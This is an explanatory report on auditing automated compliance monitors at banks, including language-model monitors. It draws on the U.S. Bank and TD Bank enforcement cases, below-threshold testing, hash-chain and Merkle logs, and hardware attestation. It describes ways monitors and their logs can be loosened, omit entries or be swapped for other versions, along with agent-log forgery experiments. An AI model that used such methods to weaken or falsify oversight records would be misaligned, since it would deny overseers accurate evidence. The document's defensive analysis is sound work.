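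Because a program can be copied exactly, a regulator with the stored messages, the instructions and the right version of the monitor can rerun last year's check. A human auditor asked to repeat last year's audit would remember what happened next. Language models do not always give the same answer to the same input, so the regulator should run each case several times and compare rates rather than single verdicts. The vendor also has to keep old versions, which it has little reason to do unless someone requires it.

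The main weakness of planted cases is that they contain only the breaches the tester thought of. If the tester uses a language model to write them, they may leave out the same kinds of breach that the monitor misses. The cases also have to stay secret, because a vendor that knows them can train its monitor to catch them and little else. Real breaches from past enforcement cases are also useful, although they over-represent the kinds of misconduct that somebody has already caught.

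A test on a copy also covers only the software. If the bank has left its best-paid sales team out of the data feed, the copy will still pass. Testers can catch this by planting cases in the live stream, as airports do when their X-ray machines add images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags. A planted message from a member of that sales team would never reach the monitor, and the missing alert would reveal the exemption. If the message did produce an alert, the tester could see whether a reviewer closed it without reading it, which would directly measure automation bias. Someone outside the bank has to hold the list of planted messages so that the bank's staff don't know which they are.

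Exact copying also repeats a monitor's mistakes. If fifty banks use the same monitor, it will miss the same kind of breach at all of them at the same time. Fifty human auditors make different mistakes, so one may catch and publicize a kind of breach that another overlooks. However, a single planted case can expose the monitor's error, and the vendor can correct it everywhere with one update.

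## Who sets the strictness of the monitor

A vendor can fix its software for every client with one update, but each client decides how strict the software is. U.S. Bank and TD Bank ran automated monitoring for years with settings so lenient that thousands of suspicious transactions went unreported. The penalty documents describe in detail how the banks chose those settings.

### Six ways to find less

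A bank can loosen any of its monitor's strictness settings and still describe the monitor truthfully. The table shows how the invented bank, whose monitor checks 1,000,000 messages a month, might do this.

| Setting | What the bank changes | What it can still truthfully report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It leaves one chat app out of the data feed | The monitor reads every message it receives |
| Rules | It drops the rule on forecasts of returns | The monitor applies every rule on its list |
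| Instructions | It tells the model to flag only explicit guarantees | The model reads each message in context |
| Threshold | It raises the score a message needs to cause an alert | A large share of alerts are real breaches |
| Exemptions | It skips staff with no breach in the past two years | The bank concentrates on higher-risk staff |
| Limit on alerts | It allows at most 50 alerts a day | Reviewers clear every alert on the same day |

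The exemption keeps being renewed because the monitor can't find a breach by someone whose messages it never reads. The new instruction might let a message such as "you can count on 6%" pass, although it looks like a clarification. An auditor who compared the right-hand column with the bank's records would find every statement accurate.

A limit on alerts can also become more lenient without anyone changing it. If the bank doubles in size and keeps the same limit, the number of alerts stays the same and the monitor misses a larger share of the breaches. A threshold instead sets how suspicious a message must be before someone reads it, so twice as many messages produce roughly twice as many alerts.

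### Why the lenient setting looks better

Suppose the invented bank is choosing between two thresholds for the same monitor, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert.

| Per month | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Breaches caught, out of 1,000 | 900 | 400 |
| Breaches missed | 100 | 600 |
| Share of alerts that are real breaches | 4.5% | 40% |
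| Hours of review | 1,667 | 83 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are real breaches. The lenient setting is about nine times as precise as the strict one and needs one reviewer for half the month, while the strict one needs about ten people. But the lenient setting misses 500 more breaches. A real bank would know every figure in the table except the total number of breaches and the number missed. A manager who judged the monitor by precision and cost would choose the lenient setting in good faith.

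The bank can estimate part of what it misses with a below-threshold test, in which reviewers read a sample of the cases that scored just too low to be flagged. Here 19,000 messages lie between the two thresholds, and 500 of them, or one in 38, are breaches. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 19,000, they should find about 26 breaches. The count would usually fall between 16 and 36 by chance, so the bank would estimate that the lenient setting adds between 300 and 690 missed breaches a month. This estimate is rough, but it rules out the possibility that there are hardly any. The test would not find the other 100 missed breaches, which are scattered among the 980,000 messages that even the strict setting passes.

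The test takes 83 hours, as long as reviewing all the lenient setting's alerts, so a bank under cost pressure will be tempted to skip it. The result also doesn't settle which threshold is right. Moving to the strict one would take about 1,580 more hours a month and catch 500 more breaches, a little over three hours for each. An honest bank might choose a threshold between the two, but after the test it would at least know the trade-off it was making.

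### U.S. Bank's limits on alerts

From 2004 to 2014, U.S. Bank looked for money laundering with SearchSpace, a commercial program. One part scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer and produced monthly alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. The vendor recommended setting it to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of an alert for every case above a given score, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018). The bank followed this advice until 2013. It cut the limit from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing.

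A second part of the program checked transactions against 22 rules, and the bank limited the alerts from the six rules that produced the most. Also, once an account had caused an alert, it could not cause another from these rules for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became and even if the first alert had led to a report to the authorities.

U.S. Bank knew what the limits were missing because it ran below-threshold tests on the capped rules from 2007. In November 2011 its staff concluded that about half of the transactions reviewed in the tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice gives a range of 30% to 80%. The usual defence of a high threshold is that it spares staff from false alerts. A manager could reasonably accept that defence at the invented bank, where a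 reviewer would have to read 38 messages to find one breach below the threshold, but it did not apply at U.S. Bank, where a reviewer needed only about two cases to find one that led to a report.

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012 instead. More than two years earlier, its anti-money-laundering officer had warned in a memo that a "regulator could very easily argue" that the tests should lead the bank to review more alerts. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped testing because the results showed that it was failing to deal with the problem.

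The limits saved money on staff. As late as 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, the bank had about 30 investigators. It hid the limits from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, mostly by leaving things out. Compliance staff did not mention flaws in the monitoring unless the OCC asked specifically. When employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that described the limits as manipulating the system's output, the chief compliance officer removed the references to the limits.

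After the OCC's questions exposed the practice in 2014, the bank reran old transactions without the restrictions. These reviews covered only six-month periods, but they produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million in transactions. About one alert in 11 led to a report, a much lower rate than in the earlier tests, probably because those tests had sampled only cases just below the limits. The reviews also covered failures unrelated to thresholds, such as the bank's failure to feed non-customers' money transfers into the program.

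The authorities announced penalties in February 2018, almost six years after the tests ended. FinCEN assessed $185 million but let the bank count its payments to the Justice Department towards much of this. Penalties from all the authorities totalled $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*. U.S. Bank's parent company admitted that it had wilfully failed to maintain an effective programme. In March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent violations, the first such penalty for a bank compliance officer over a programme's failures.

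### What TD Bank left out

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as part of a plea agreement, TD managers knew about the U.S. Bank case. One of them told an internal oversight committee that TD tested below each of its thresholds, whereas U.S. Bank had ignored or discontinued such tests. In fact, TD had effectively stopped testing by the start of 2018, and it tested only one of about 40 monitoring rules from then through 2022.

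TD's worst setting was the scope of its monitoring. From about 2011, its system did not check domestic electronic transfers through the clearing house that handles payments such as wages and bills. It also left out most cheques and all transfers between accounts at TD. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank left 92% of its transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside automated monitoring. They made up 74% of the total value of its transactions.

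The two shares differ because the payments TD monitored were larger. The figures imply an average of about $5,000 for a monitored payment and $1,250 for an unmonitored one. A bank could reasonably give priority to large payments, but launderers often split large sums into small ones. Neither share measures how much crime TD missed, since the unmonitored payments included many low-risk ones. FinCEN put the suspicious transactions that TD failed to report at about $1.5 billion, a tiny part of the $18.3 trillion, but TD had not yet hired the consultant who would search its old records for more.

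TD's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a threshold can make a monitor ineffective even when it receives the data. In August 2020 TD added personal Zelle payments to two existing rules for bank wires. The rules flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so Zelle payments could hardly ever trigger an alert. In July 2021 TD's managers told the OCC that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, but an examiner would have learned little from it without comparing the thresholds with the cap.

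The bank's executives also expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. From 2014 to late 2022 it added no new monitoring rules and removed at least nine. It made few changes, most of them meant to reduce the number of alerts and the cost of reviewing them.

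Three money-laundering networks exploited the gaps to move more than $670 million through TD Bank. The leader of the largest network had tried many institutions and chose TD for most of the money because its procedures were by far the most permissive. FinCEN fined TD $1.3 billion, its largest penalty ever against a bank, and placed the repairs under independent supervision for four years.

### What carries over to AI

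Both banks used conventional systems built on fixed rules and, at U.S. Bank, a statistical score, so neither case is evidence of how well language models detect breaches. But the main failures had little to do with the technology. A better program at TD would still have missed the payments that the bank did not connect to it, and a monitor limited to 500 alerts a month will drop any beyond that.

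If a language model reads the invented bank's 20,000 alerts and passes 2,000 of them to people, the bank can afford the strict threshold with one or two reviewers. This weakens both banks' excuse that they lacked the staff to review more alerts. But the language model has its own threshold and instructions. A bank that wants fewer findings can keep the model that raises the alerts strict, report that model's catch rate, and loosen the language model. A below-threshold test would therefore have to include alerts that the language model dismissed.

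Written instructions are also harder to test than a numerical threshold. Raising a threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 makes a monitor more lenient, but nobody can tell in advance how much the monitor will miss if the bank changes "flag any promise of a return" to "flag clear promises of a return". If the model answers only yes or no, the bank can't use the usual test of sampling messages that scored just below the threshold. It would have to run both versions of the instruction on the same month's messages and have someone read a sample of those on which the results differ.

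A vendor's update can also make a monitor more lenient even if the bank leaves its threshold unchanged. A score of 0.8 from the new version of a model may not mean what it did in the old one, so the bank needs to repeat the test after each update.

### The case for letting firms choose

TD also shows the problem with settings that aren't tailored to the customer. Its system applied the same rules and dollar thresholds to a Fortune 500 company as to a business with a single owner. A consultant found in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff couldn't concentrate on high-risk customers and transactions. TD's monitoring was thus too strict in some places and missed risks in others. A single official setting for all banks would probably have the same fault on a larger scale.

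A stricter monitor can also lead to fewer findings if the firm doesn't hire enough reviewers to sort real alerts from false ones. Suppose the invented bank adopts the strict threshold but employs only two reviewers, who work 320 hours a month between them. They would have less than a minute for each of the 20,000 flagged messages. If they recognized only four in ten of the 900 breaches at that speed, they would find 360. With the lenient threshold, they would have time to read every flagged message carefully and could find all 400 breaches.

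This argument does not justify U.S. Bank's limits on alerts, because half of the tested cases below the limits should have been reported and the bank could have hired more people. FinCEN noted that it had already told the industry that setting alert limits to suit the number of staff was reckless. The argument is sound only when a bank has measured what falls below its limits and has staffed its reviews sensibly.

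Regulators have recently given more weight to the case for discretion. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) describes its proposed rules as a move away from "check-the-box" compliance that gives firms more freedom to direct resources to higher risks. The proposal replaces a 2024 draft. According to FinCEN, banks had complained that under that draft examiners might still penalize them for moving resources away from low-risk customers.

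Under the proposal, once a bank has properly established a programme, banking regulators could bring certain actions only for the most serious failures in carrying it out, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. Examiners and auditors are not to substitute their subjective judgment for a bank's own risk-based programme, according to Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs*. The law firm Pillsbury quotes FinCEN as saying that firms that experiment responsibly with new technology would face no added risk of enforcement solely for using it.

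TD's failures were surely serious enough to meet the proposed standard, but a moderately lenient threshold might not meet it. TD's programme also looked adequate on paper, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether regulators asked for more than documents before accepting that a bank had "properly established" its programme. An examiner who merely thought a threshold too high could be accused of substituting a subjective judgment. Results from a below-threshold test would give the examiner a better answer, since the number of breaches in a sample is largely a matter of fact. Such tests will matter more if the rule becomes final in this form.

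### A gap in the guidance on models

American bank regulators also have guidance on testing banks' mathematical models. The OCC and two other regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks should check a model before they use it, compare its output with real outcomes, and keep watching its performance. They should also validate models they buy from vendors, and document and justify any changes made to suit their own business. A below-threshold test fits this advice well.

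However, the guidance excludes generative AI (which produces text), agentic AI (which carries out tasks on its own) and simple rule-based software. It covers a monitor that scores payments statistically but not a chatbot-style model that reads staff messages, even though the model's instructions are harder to test. The regulators leave banks to decide what controls the excluded tools need.

The guidance is not binding either. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering and said that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, so more specific advice may follow.

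One sentence in the new guidance makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organizes its risk management. U.S. Bank's experience supports this in part. The manager of SearchSpace wrote a validation of the system and asked a colleague to sign it, with the assurance that signing did not amount to validating anything. The colleague only read the document, so the second person added nothing. But the manager also admitted to the colleague that a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that the colleague would do until a regulator forced the bank to pay for one. Someone with no responsibility for the system might well have done more.

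### Minimum settings

A regulator could forbid the most lenient settings, and this would work best for the settings that decide which payments the monitor checks. A rule could require every type of payment to reach the monitor unless the bank writes down a reason for leaving it out and reviews that reason each year. TD would have struggled to comply, because it did not systematically review its exclusions for more than a decade. In 2012 it raised its own risk rating for domestic electronic transfers to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them, and an executive rejected a proposal to start. A yearly review would have required the bank to reconsider that decision.

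A ban on capping alerts according to staffing would also be simple to enforce, since an examiner can see from the configuration whether the monitor stops after a fixed number of alerts.

Minimum thresholds are harder to write because a score of 0.8 from one vendor's model is not equivalent to 0.8 from another's. The regulator would have to express the minimum as a result, such as the share of planted breaches that each monitor must catch. Criminals could also keep their payments just below any published threshold. Structuring, the splitting of cash transactions to avoid reports, exists because of the $10,000 reporting line, and a public threshold for suspicious payments would encourage the same behaviour. When banks' thresholds are private and differ, launderers at least have to guess them.

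A regulator's minimum can also become the normal setting. If a bank's own analysis supported a stricter one, its managers could object to the extra cost on the grounds that the regulator had already decided what was enough. Minimums therefore work better for scope and alert limits, where the worst choices are obvious, than for thresholds.

### Approval of changes

The FFIEC, the council of bank regulators, already expects a compliance officer or senior manager to approve changes to a monitor's settings. At U.S. Bank, that approval would have come from the people who defended the alert limits. In 2012 the outgoing officials, including the chief compliance officer, discouraged their successors from removing the limits or telling the OCC about them, and said the OCC already knew. The approver needs to be someone whose budget does not depend on the number of alerts, such as an independent director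 on the bank's audit committee.

It would also make sense to let a bank tighten a setting whenever it liked but require approval to loosen one. With an AI monitor, the bank would first have to show how the change affected the monitor's results on stored messages, because it isn't always clear from an instruction's wording whether it will make the monitor stricter or looser.

Requiring approval for changes does little about settings that nobody changes. TD's main failure was keeping old rules while its customers moved to new ways of paying. For example, it stopped updating its list of the riskiest countries after 2013. More paperwork for changes might have given its managers another reason to postpone them. A rule on approval should therefore come with a fixed date by which someone must review each setting, changed or not. Both requirements are of little use unless the bank also keeps a record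 of past settings that it can't later rewrite.

### Compulsory below-threshold tests

U.S. Bank's tests found transactions that its monitoring had missed, and the bank was free to stop testing. The tests also weakened its legal position, because they helped the government show that managers knew about the missed transactions. A bank that tests voluntarily thus creates evidence against itself, and one that never tests can more easily plead ignorance, although that defence did not save TD. Making the tests compulsory would remove most of the advantage of not testing.

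For the test to be useful, someone other than the bank's managers should draw the sample. Reviewers should receive the sampled cases mixed in with ordinary alerts, so that they don't know which ones the monitor passed. The regulator should receive the results, along with the settings in force at the time.

The regulator would also have to decide what result requires action. If a rule said that a bank must lower its threshold or explain itself whenever more than one in ten cases below the threshold were breaches, U.S. Bank would easily have exceeded that limit in 2011. The invented bank, at one in 38, would not, although its lenient setting misses 600 of 1,000 breaches. When breaches are rare, a low rate below the threshold can still mean many missed breaches. The regulator should therefore consider the estimated total of missed breaches and their seriousness as well as the rate.

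Messages that score just below the threshold probably contain more breaches than those further down, so a bank that reads only the first 1,000 can't apply the breach rate it finds to all 19,000. It would need to sample messages at several score levels, which adds little work if the total number it reads stays the same.

Below-threshold tests also miss breaches that other settings hide. U.S. Bank's 90-day rule suppressed alerts on accounts whose activity scored high enough to trigger an alert. According to FinCEN, a review of just three monitoring rules in 2013 estimated that the 90-day rule had hidden nearly 7,000 alerts worth investigating. A good testing rule would therefore cover exempted staff, excluded payment types and suppressed alerts as well as low scores. At TD, managers would have learned more from a modest sample of the unmonitored transfers than from any adjustment to the thresholds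 on the 8% they did monitor.

The two cases support compulsory tests more strongly than the other remedies here, because the tests measure what a lenient setting misses, whatever the bank's reason for choosing it. They also let the bank choose its setting, which fits the discretion FinCEN wants to give. Their main weakness is expense. A small bank could reasonably run a test once a year, or share reviewers with other small banks.

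### Budgets and signatures

Both banks set the budget first and then chose settings to fit it. A U.S. Bank employee wrote in internal notes that the number of alerts investigated was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". With a separate compliance budget, a bank would instead choose settings according to its risks, count the alerts they produced, and then fund enough reviewers to read them.

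Regulators can check this by comparing the number of alerts with the number of reviewers. If the invented bank flags 20,000 messages a month and has two reviewers, it is either closing alerts unread or about to raise the threshold. The government asked the court to require U.S. Bank to meet with FinCEN every year for two years to explain why its resources were sufficient and what independent testing it had done. Regulators could ask the same two questions in ordinary supervision.

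A protected budget helps less if the people in charge of it gain by underspending. In their self-assessments, TD's two senior anti-money-laundering executives both praised their own ability to work within the flat budget. Boards would have to stop rewarding compliance managers for low costs, and a regulator can encourage that change but can't easily supervise it. Spending also doesn't guarantee detection, since a bank can pay many people to review the wrong alerts.

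The remaining remedy is to make a named person answer for the system. Part 504, a New York Department of Financial Services rule that took effect in 2017, combines this with several of the remedies above. Covered banks must document their detection rules, thresholds and underlying assumptions, control and audit changes, and test and fund the monitoring system. Each year the board or a senior officer must sign a statement that, to the best of their knowledge, the system complies.

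The department's first draft would have barred a bank from altering its monitoring on the grounds that it lacked the resources to review the alerts, which is close to what U.S. Bank did. The draft also warned officers of criminal penalties for false certifications. The final rule dropped both provisions. Part 504 covers banks that New York charters or licenses, so it does not apply to national banks such as U.S. Bank and TD.

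Having to sign gives the officer a strong reason to ask questions, especially after LaFontaine's fine. But an officer who signs "to the best of their knowledge" has less to fear if they know little. In 2020 the executive responsible for TD's US programme regularly received reports that singled out accounts linked to the bank's largest launderer, but did not read them carefully and wrongly assumed that colleagues were also receiving them.

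An officer's signature would be more useful if the form required facts instead of an assurance. The form could require the officer to state how many messages or payments the monitor did not receive, how many cases reviewers read in the latest below-threshold test, and how many of those cases were breaches. Officers then couldn't protect themselves by not knowing, because they would have to find out these numbers to complete the form.

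## Tamper-evident logs and proof of which monitor ran

An officer who must state how many messages the monitor did not receive has to get the number from the bank's own records. If the bank can edit those records afterwards, the officer may unknowingly sign a false number. Cryptography can make such edits detectable, and secure hardware can show an outsider which version of a monitor produced a verdict. Neither can reveal a message that the bank kept out of both the monitor and the log, so a regulator also needs a second record that the bank does not write.

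### What the log needs to hold

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim about an AI system can be checked only if it names the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes them. "Our monitor screens customer messages" omits most of this. A checkable version would be "In March, the monitor read every email and chat to a customer under version 3 of the bank's rules." To test that, an outsider would need a log with at least these entries.

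| Entry | Example at the invented bank | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor's release 4.2 | Whether an update made the monitor more lenient |
| Instructions | "Flag any promise of a return" | Whether the bank softened the wording |
| Thresholds, exemptions and limits | Flag at 0.7, no exempt staff | Whether the settings match what the bank told its examiner |
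| Fingerprint of the input | A short code computed from the message | Whether the monitor read the message the customer received |
| Score and verdict | 0.64, passed | How many breaches lie just below the threshold |
| Human decision | Reviewer 12 closed the alert after 40 seconds | Whether reviewers read what they close |
| Change of settings | Old value, new value, date, reason, approver | Who loosened the monitor, and when |
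| Change of vendor | Date, trial results, last entry of the old log | Whether the bank switched after a jump in alerts |

A bank that saves only the alerts, because those are what its reviewers work on, throws away the scores it would need for a below-threshold test. At a kilobyte per message, saving everything for the hypothetical bank's million monthly messages would take only about one gigabyte a month.

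The log can leave out the messages themselves. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, keeps the sensitive text in a separate encrypted field and erases it when the retention period ends, while the fingerprint and the decision stay in the log. A bank using this method could delete a customer's data and still prove what the monitor decided. Anyone could identify a very short message, such as "yes", by computing its fingerprint and looking for it in the log. Adding a secret random number to each message before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

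### A chain of three records

The fingerprint is the output of a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Engineers use this to link the records of a log, so that each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

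H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with record i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log contains three records.

1. On 1 March the bank raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9. The log stores h(1) = H(h(0), record 1).
2. On 2 March a message promising a 6% return scores 0.8, and the monitor passes it. The log stores h(2) = H(h(1), record 2).
3. On 3 March the bank lowers the threshold to 0.7 again. The log stores h(3) = H(h(2), record 3).

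In June a customer complains about the message, and somebody at the bank edits record 1 so that the threshold seems never to have moved. Anyone who recomputes h(1) gets a different value from the stored one. If the editor replaces h(1) too, h(2) no longer matches, and if they replace h(2), h(3) no longer matches.

But the bank has the whole log and the hash function is public, so the culprit can quickly recompute all three values and produce a new chain with no errors. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) makes the same point about its own log, saying that the final value alone doesn't prove who made it. The forgery fails only if somebody outside the bank wrote down the original h(3) in March. That person doesn't need to see any of the records, because h(3) depends on all of them.

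The bank should send the value to someone outside its control, such as the regulator, a commercial time-stamping service or a public register. Sending it to a separate department isn't enough, because a log that stays under the operator's control doesn't remove the need to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out. The bank should send the value at fixed times, perhaps every hour, because it can still rewrite anything it has added since the last one. If it could choose when to send the value, it could alter recent entries first.

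The chain can also connect two vendors' logs. If the first record in the new vendor's log contains the last hash from the old vendor's log, the bank can't remove the old vendor's final weeks without detection. A regulator would most want to see those weeks if the bank left because the monitor was strict.

### Proving one record among a million

A chain makes it awkward for an outsider to check a single record. To confirm that record 2 belongs to the chain, a court would need h(1) and every later record up to the value the regulator holds, perhaps hundreds of thousands of entries about other customers.

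A Merkle tree solves this by arranging the hashes in pairs. Suppose the log has four records, A, B, C and D. The bank hashes each record, hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then combines those two hashes into one, called the root. The regulator holds the root. To prove that C is in the log, the bank hands over C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The court hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D, combines the result with the hash of A and B, and checks the final hash against the root. The court learns nothing about the contents of A, B or D.

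Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold, and 20 levels are enough for 1,048,576. The bank therefore needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, to prove that one message is among its million. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has long used the method at scale. *NovaFabric* (2026) lists it among the foundations of its own logging system for AI agents.

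### Events that never reach the log

Hash chains and trees protect only recorded entries. If the salesperson's message never entered the log, every hash still matches and the root is still correct. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another such log, states that it does not try to provide completeness. *Mandato* (2026) claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but its log can only show that no recorded entry has since disappeared.

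In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a hash chain protects a record when the program that runs an AI coding agent also writes that record. In 14 runs they made one such program leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The program's own hash chain verified all 28 false records. They also examined 16 widely used frameworks for running agents and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them.

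Careful reading did not help much either. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and showed the originals and the altered copies to AI models and human volunteers. The most reliable model noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean records. The volunteers, by majority vote, noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean ones.

The researchers placed a separate program between the agent and the outside world to record everything that passed, then compared this record with the agent's own log. Entries missing from the agent's log had been left out, and entries found only there had been invented by the agent's program. In 84 runs for which the researchers fixed the rules beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on an unaltered record. These were short programming tasks, and a bank's systems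 are messier, but a compliance monitor that keeps its own log could also omit or invent entries.

Zhao proves in a simple model that no analysis of the first record, however clever, can replace the second. Two different versions of March could leave the same log. In one, the bank's staff sent three messages, all lawful. In the other, they also sent a fourth, which broke the rules, and kept it out of the log. Any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both, and a yes or no would be wrong in one of them. The log alone therefore cannot settle whether every message complied. But one proven breach is enough to refute the claim that they all did, even if much of the log is missing, so a regulator needs far less evidence to catch a bank than the bank needs to clear itself.

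### Counting from the outside

The simplest second record is a count. Suppose the invented bank's mail and chat providers report that its staff sent 1,000,000 messages to customers in March, while the monitor's log has 940,000 entries. Somebody then has to explain the other 60,000. The reason may be harmless, such as a branch testing a new chat program, but the regulator knows to ask about the missing messages. Separate counts for each channel and day make the gap easier to locate.

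This would have exposed TD Bank's largest failure without any judgment about thresholds. The clearing house that handles domestic electronic transfers knows how many it passes on for each bank, and TD's monitor checked none of them. Transfers between two accounts at TD never leave the bank, so no outsider counts them. For those, the count can come from the bank's own ledger, since TD could hardly falsify it without making customers' balances wrong, and financial auditors examine it for other reasons.

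Totals alone are fairly easy to fake. A bank that is 60,000 entries short could fill the log with invented birthday greetings. Matching the fingerprints of individual messages prevents this, because the invented ones would have no counterpart at the mail provider. It also catches a bank that removes the words "guaranteed return" from a message before the monitor reads it. Dai and colleagues tried something similar, changing a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The false result also got into the record of the model's traffic. They caught it in all 11 runs where it happened, because they had separately recorded how the test program ended.

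The second record has to come from a party the bank can't instruct. Zhao treats a mail gateway run by another team as independent, which is reasonable when the question is whether one department has misbehaved, but less convincing when the whole bank saves money by missing breaches. If a monitor uses a language model over the internet, the model's provider may be a better source, because it often stores its own copy of each request. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 such requests, and all of them matched their second record exactly.

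Neither the bank nor its mail provider counts messages sent on private apps, so a regulator has no second record of them within reach. The client holds the only other copy, which a regulator will normally see only after a complaint.

### Which monitor ran

The log also can't prove that the software named in it is the software that ran. A bank could record the strict release 4.2 while running an older, more lenient one. A regulator with its own copy of the monitor could check by running the stored messages through it again. But vendors are reluctant to hand over their models, and banks can't freely share customers' messages.

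Remote attestation is a way round both problems. It relies on processors with a sealed area, called an enclave, whose contents even the owner's administrators cannot read or alter. For one message at the invented bank it would work like this:

1. The bank loads the monitor into the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the program and the configuration loaded with it, which engineers call the measurement.
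2. The regulator sends a random number, so that the bank can't answer with an old proof.
3. The monitor reads the message and gives its verdict. It then passes the hash of both to the hardware.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, that hash and the random number with a secret key. The manufacturer, or the cloud company that owns the machine, vouches for the key.
5. The regulator checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the value for the approved version of the monitor. If the bank changed one line of the program, the two values differ.

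Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for guardrails, the programs that screen an AI agent's answers for harmful or false content. They attacked it by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed document, or the answer the user received. The check detected all 210 attempts.

According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), an approved measurement identifies good code only if it traces back to source code that somebody has audited and that others can rebuild exactly. Otherwise the regulator can tell that the bank is running the same program as last month, but not what the program does.

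The measurement may also leave out the settings, which matter as much as the code. In many systems the hardware measures only what the machine loads when it starts, so it misses a threshold or instruction that arrives later. Duddu and colleagues found a similar gap in their own design, where the signature doesn't directly confirm that certain restrictions on an agent were switched on. To cover its settings, a compliance monitor would have to hash its settings file and include the hash in what the hardware signs with every verdict.

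If a monitor sends messages to a language model run by another company, the attestation covers the program that makes the request but not the model that answers it. Jin and colleagues' system worked this way, and they leave it to the user to decide whether to trust the outside service.

### What secure hardware costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses the technique to test AI models for developers and auditors who don't trust each other. The developer loads the encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed result that identifies the exact model and test by their hashes. Users can later ask for proof that the model answering them is the one the enclave tested. Neither side sees the other's secrets, so a regulator could test a vendor's monitor with planted messages that the vendor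 never reads.

The prototype ran a small language model on ordinary processors because the enclave it used could not include a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $2.61 on the same kind of machine without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave was thus about 48 times as expensive as a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the machine without an enclave.

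If a message and the monitor's instructions together take 500 tokens, checking the invented bank's million messages this way would cost $29,000 a month instead of $600. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with graphics processors to cut the cost to about five times that of ordinary checking, which would be $3,000 a month for the bank.

Newer systems suggest that they were too cautious. Duddu and colleagues ran AI agents on an Nvidia graphics processor with an enclave, together with a monitor that blocked forbidden actions and used a language model to judge whether disclosures of personal data were lawful. Producing the proofs added less than 1% to the running time. Jin and colleagues measured delays of 25% to 38%, mostly from encryption and from routing traffic in and out of the enclave. Their server cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the cheapest one that could have done the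 job without an enclave, but the difference would be negligible for a large bank.

Signing verdicts one at a time would still be slow. *EnclaveX* (2026) needed about 1.2 seconds to attest an enclave spanning a CPU and a GPU, so a million separate attestations would take almost two weeks. Duddu and colleagues instead link all the records in a hash chain, and the hardware signs only the final value. A bank could do the same every hour and send the signed value to its regulator, which would then have the outside copy that the chain needs and proof of which program wrote the records.

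### Trusting the chip

An attestation is trustworthy only if the hardware that produces it is secure. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves by observing traces that a computation leaves outside the enclave, interrupting the computation at chosen moments, or interfering with the machine's memory. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws with updates. The signed measurement can include the machine's firmware version, so a regulator can refuse attestations from machines that lack a fix. But the regulator may not learn of a flaw until long after someone has exploited it.

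Attacks by people with physical access to the machine running the monitor are the most relevant here, because the bank may own it. Duddu and colleagues explicitly leave them out of their design. Running the monitor at a cloud company would keep the bank's staff away from the machine, but the regulator would then have to trust the cloud company. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation also vouch for each machine, so that a valid signature from an unknown machine is not enough. This adds about five milliseconds to each check.

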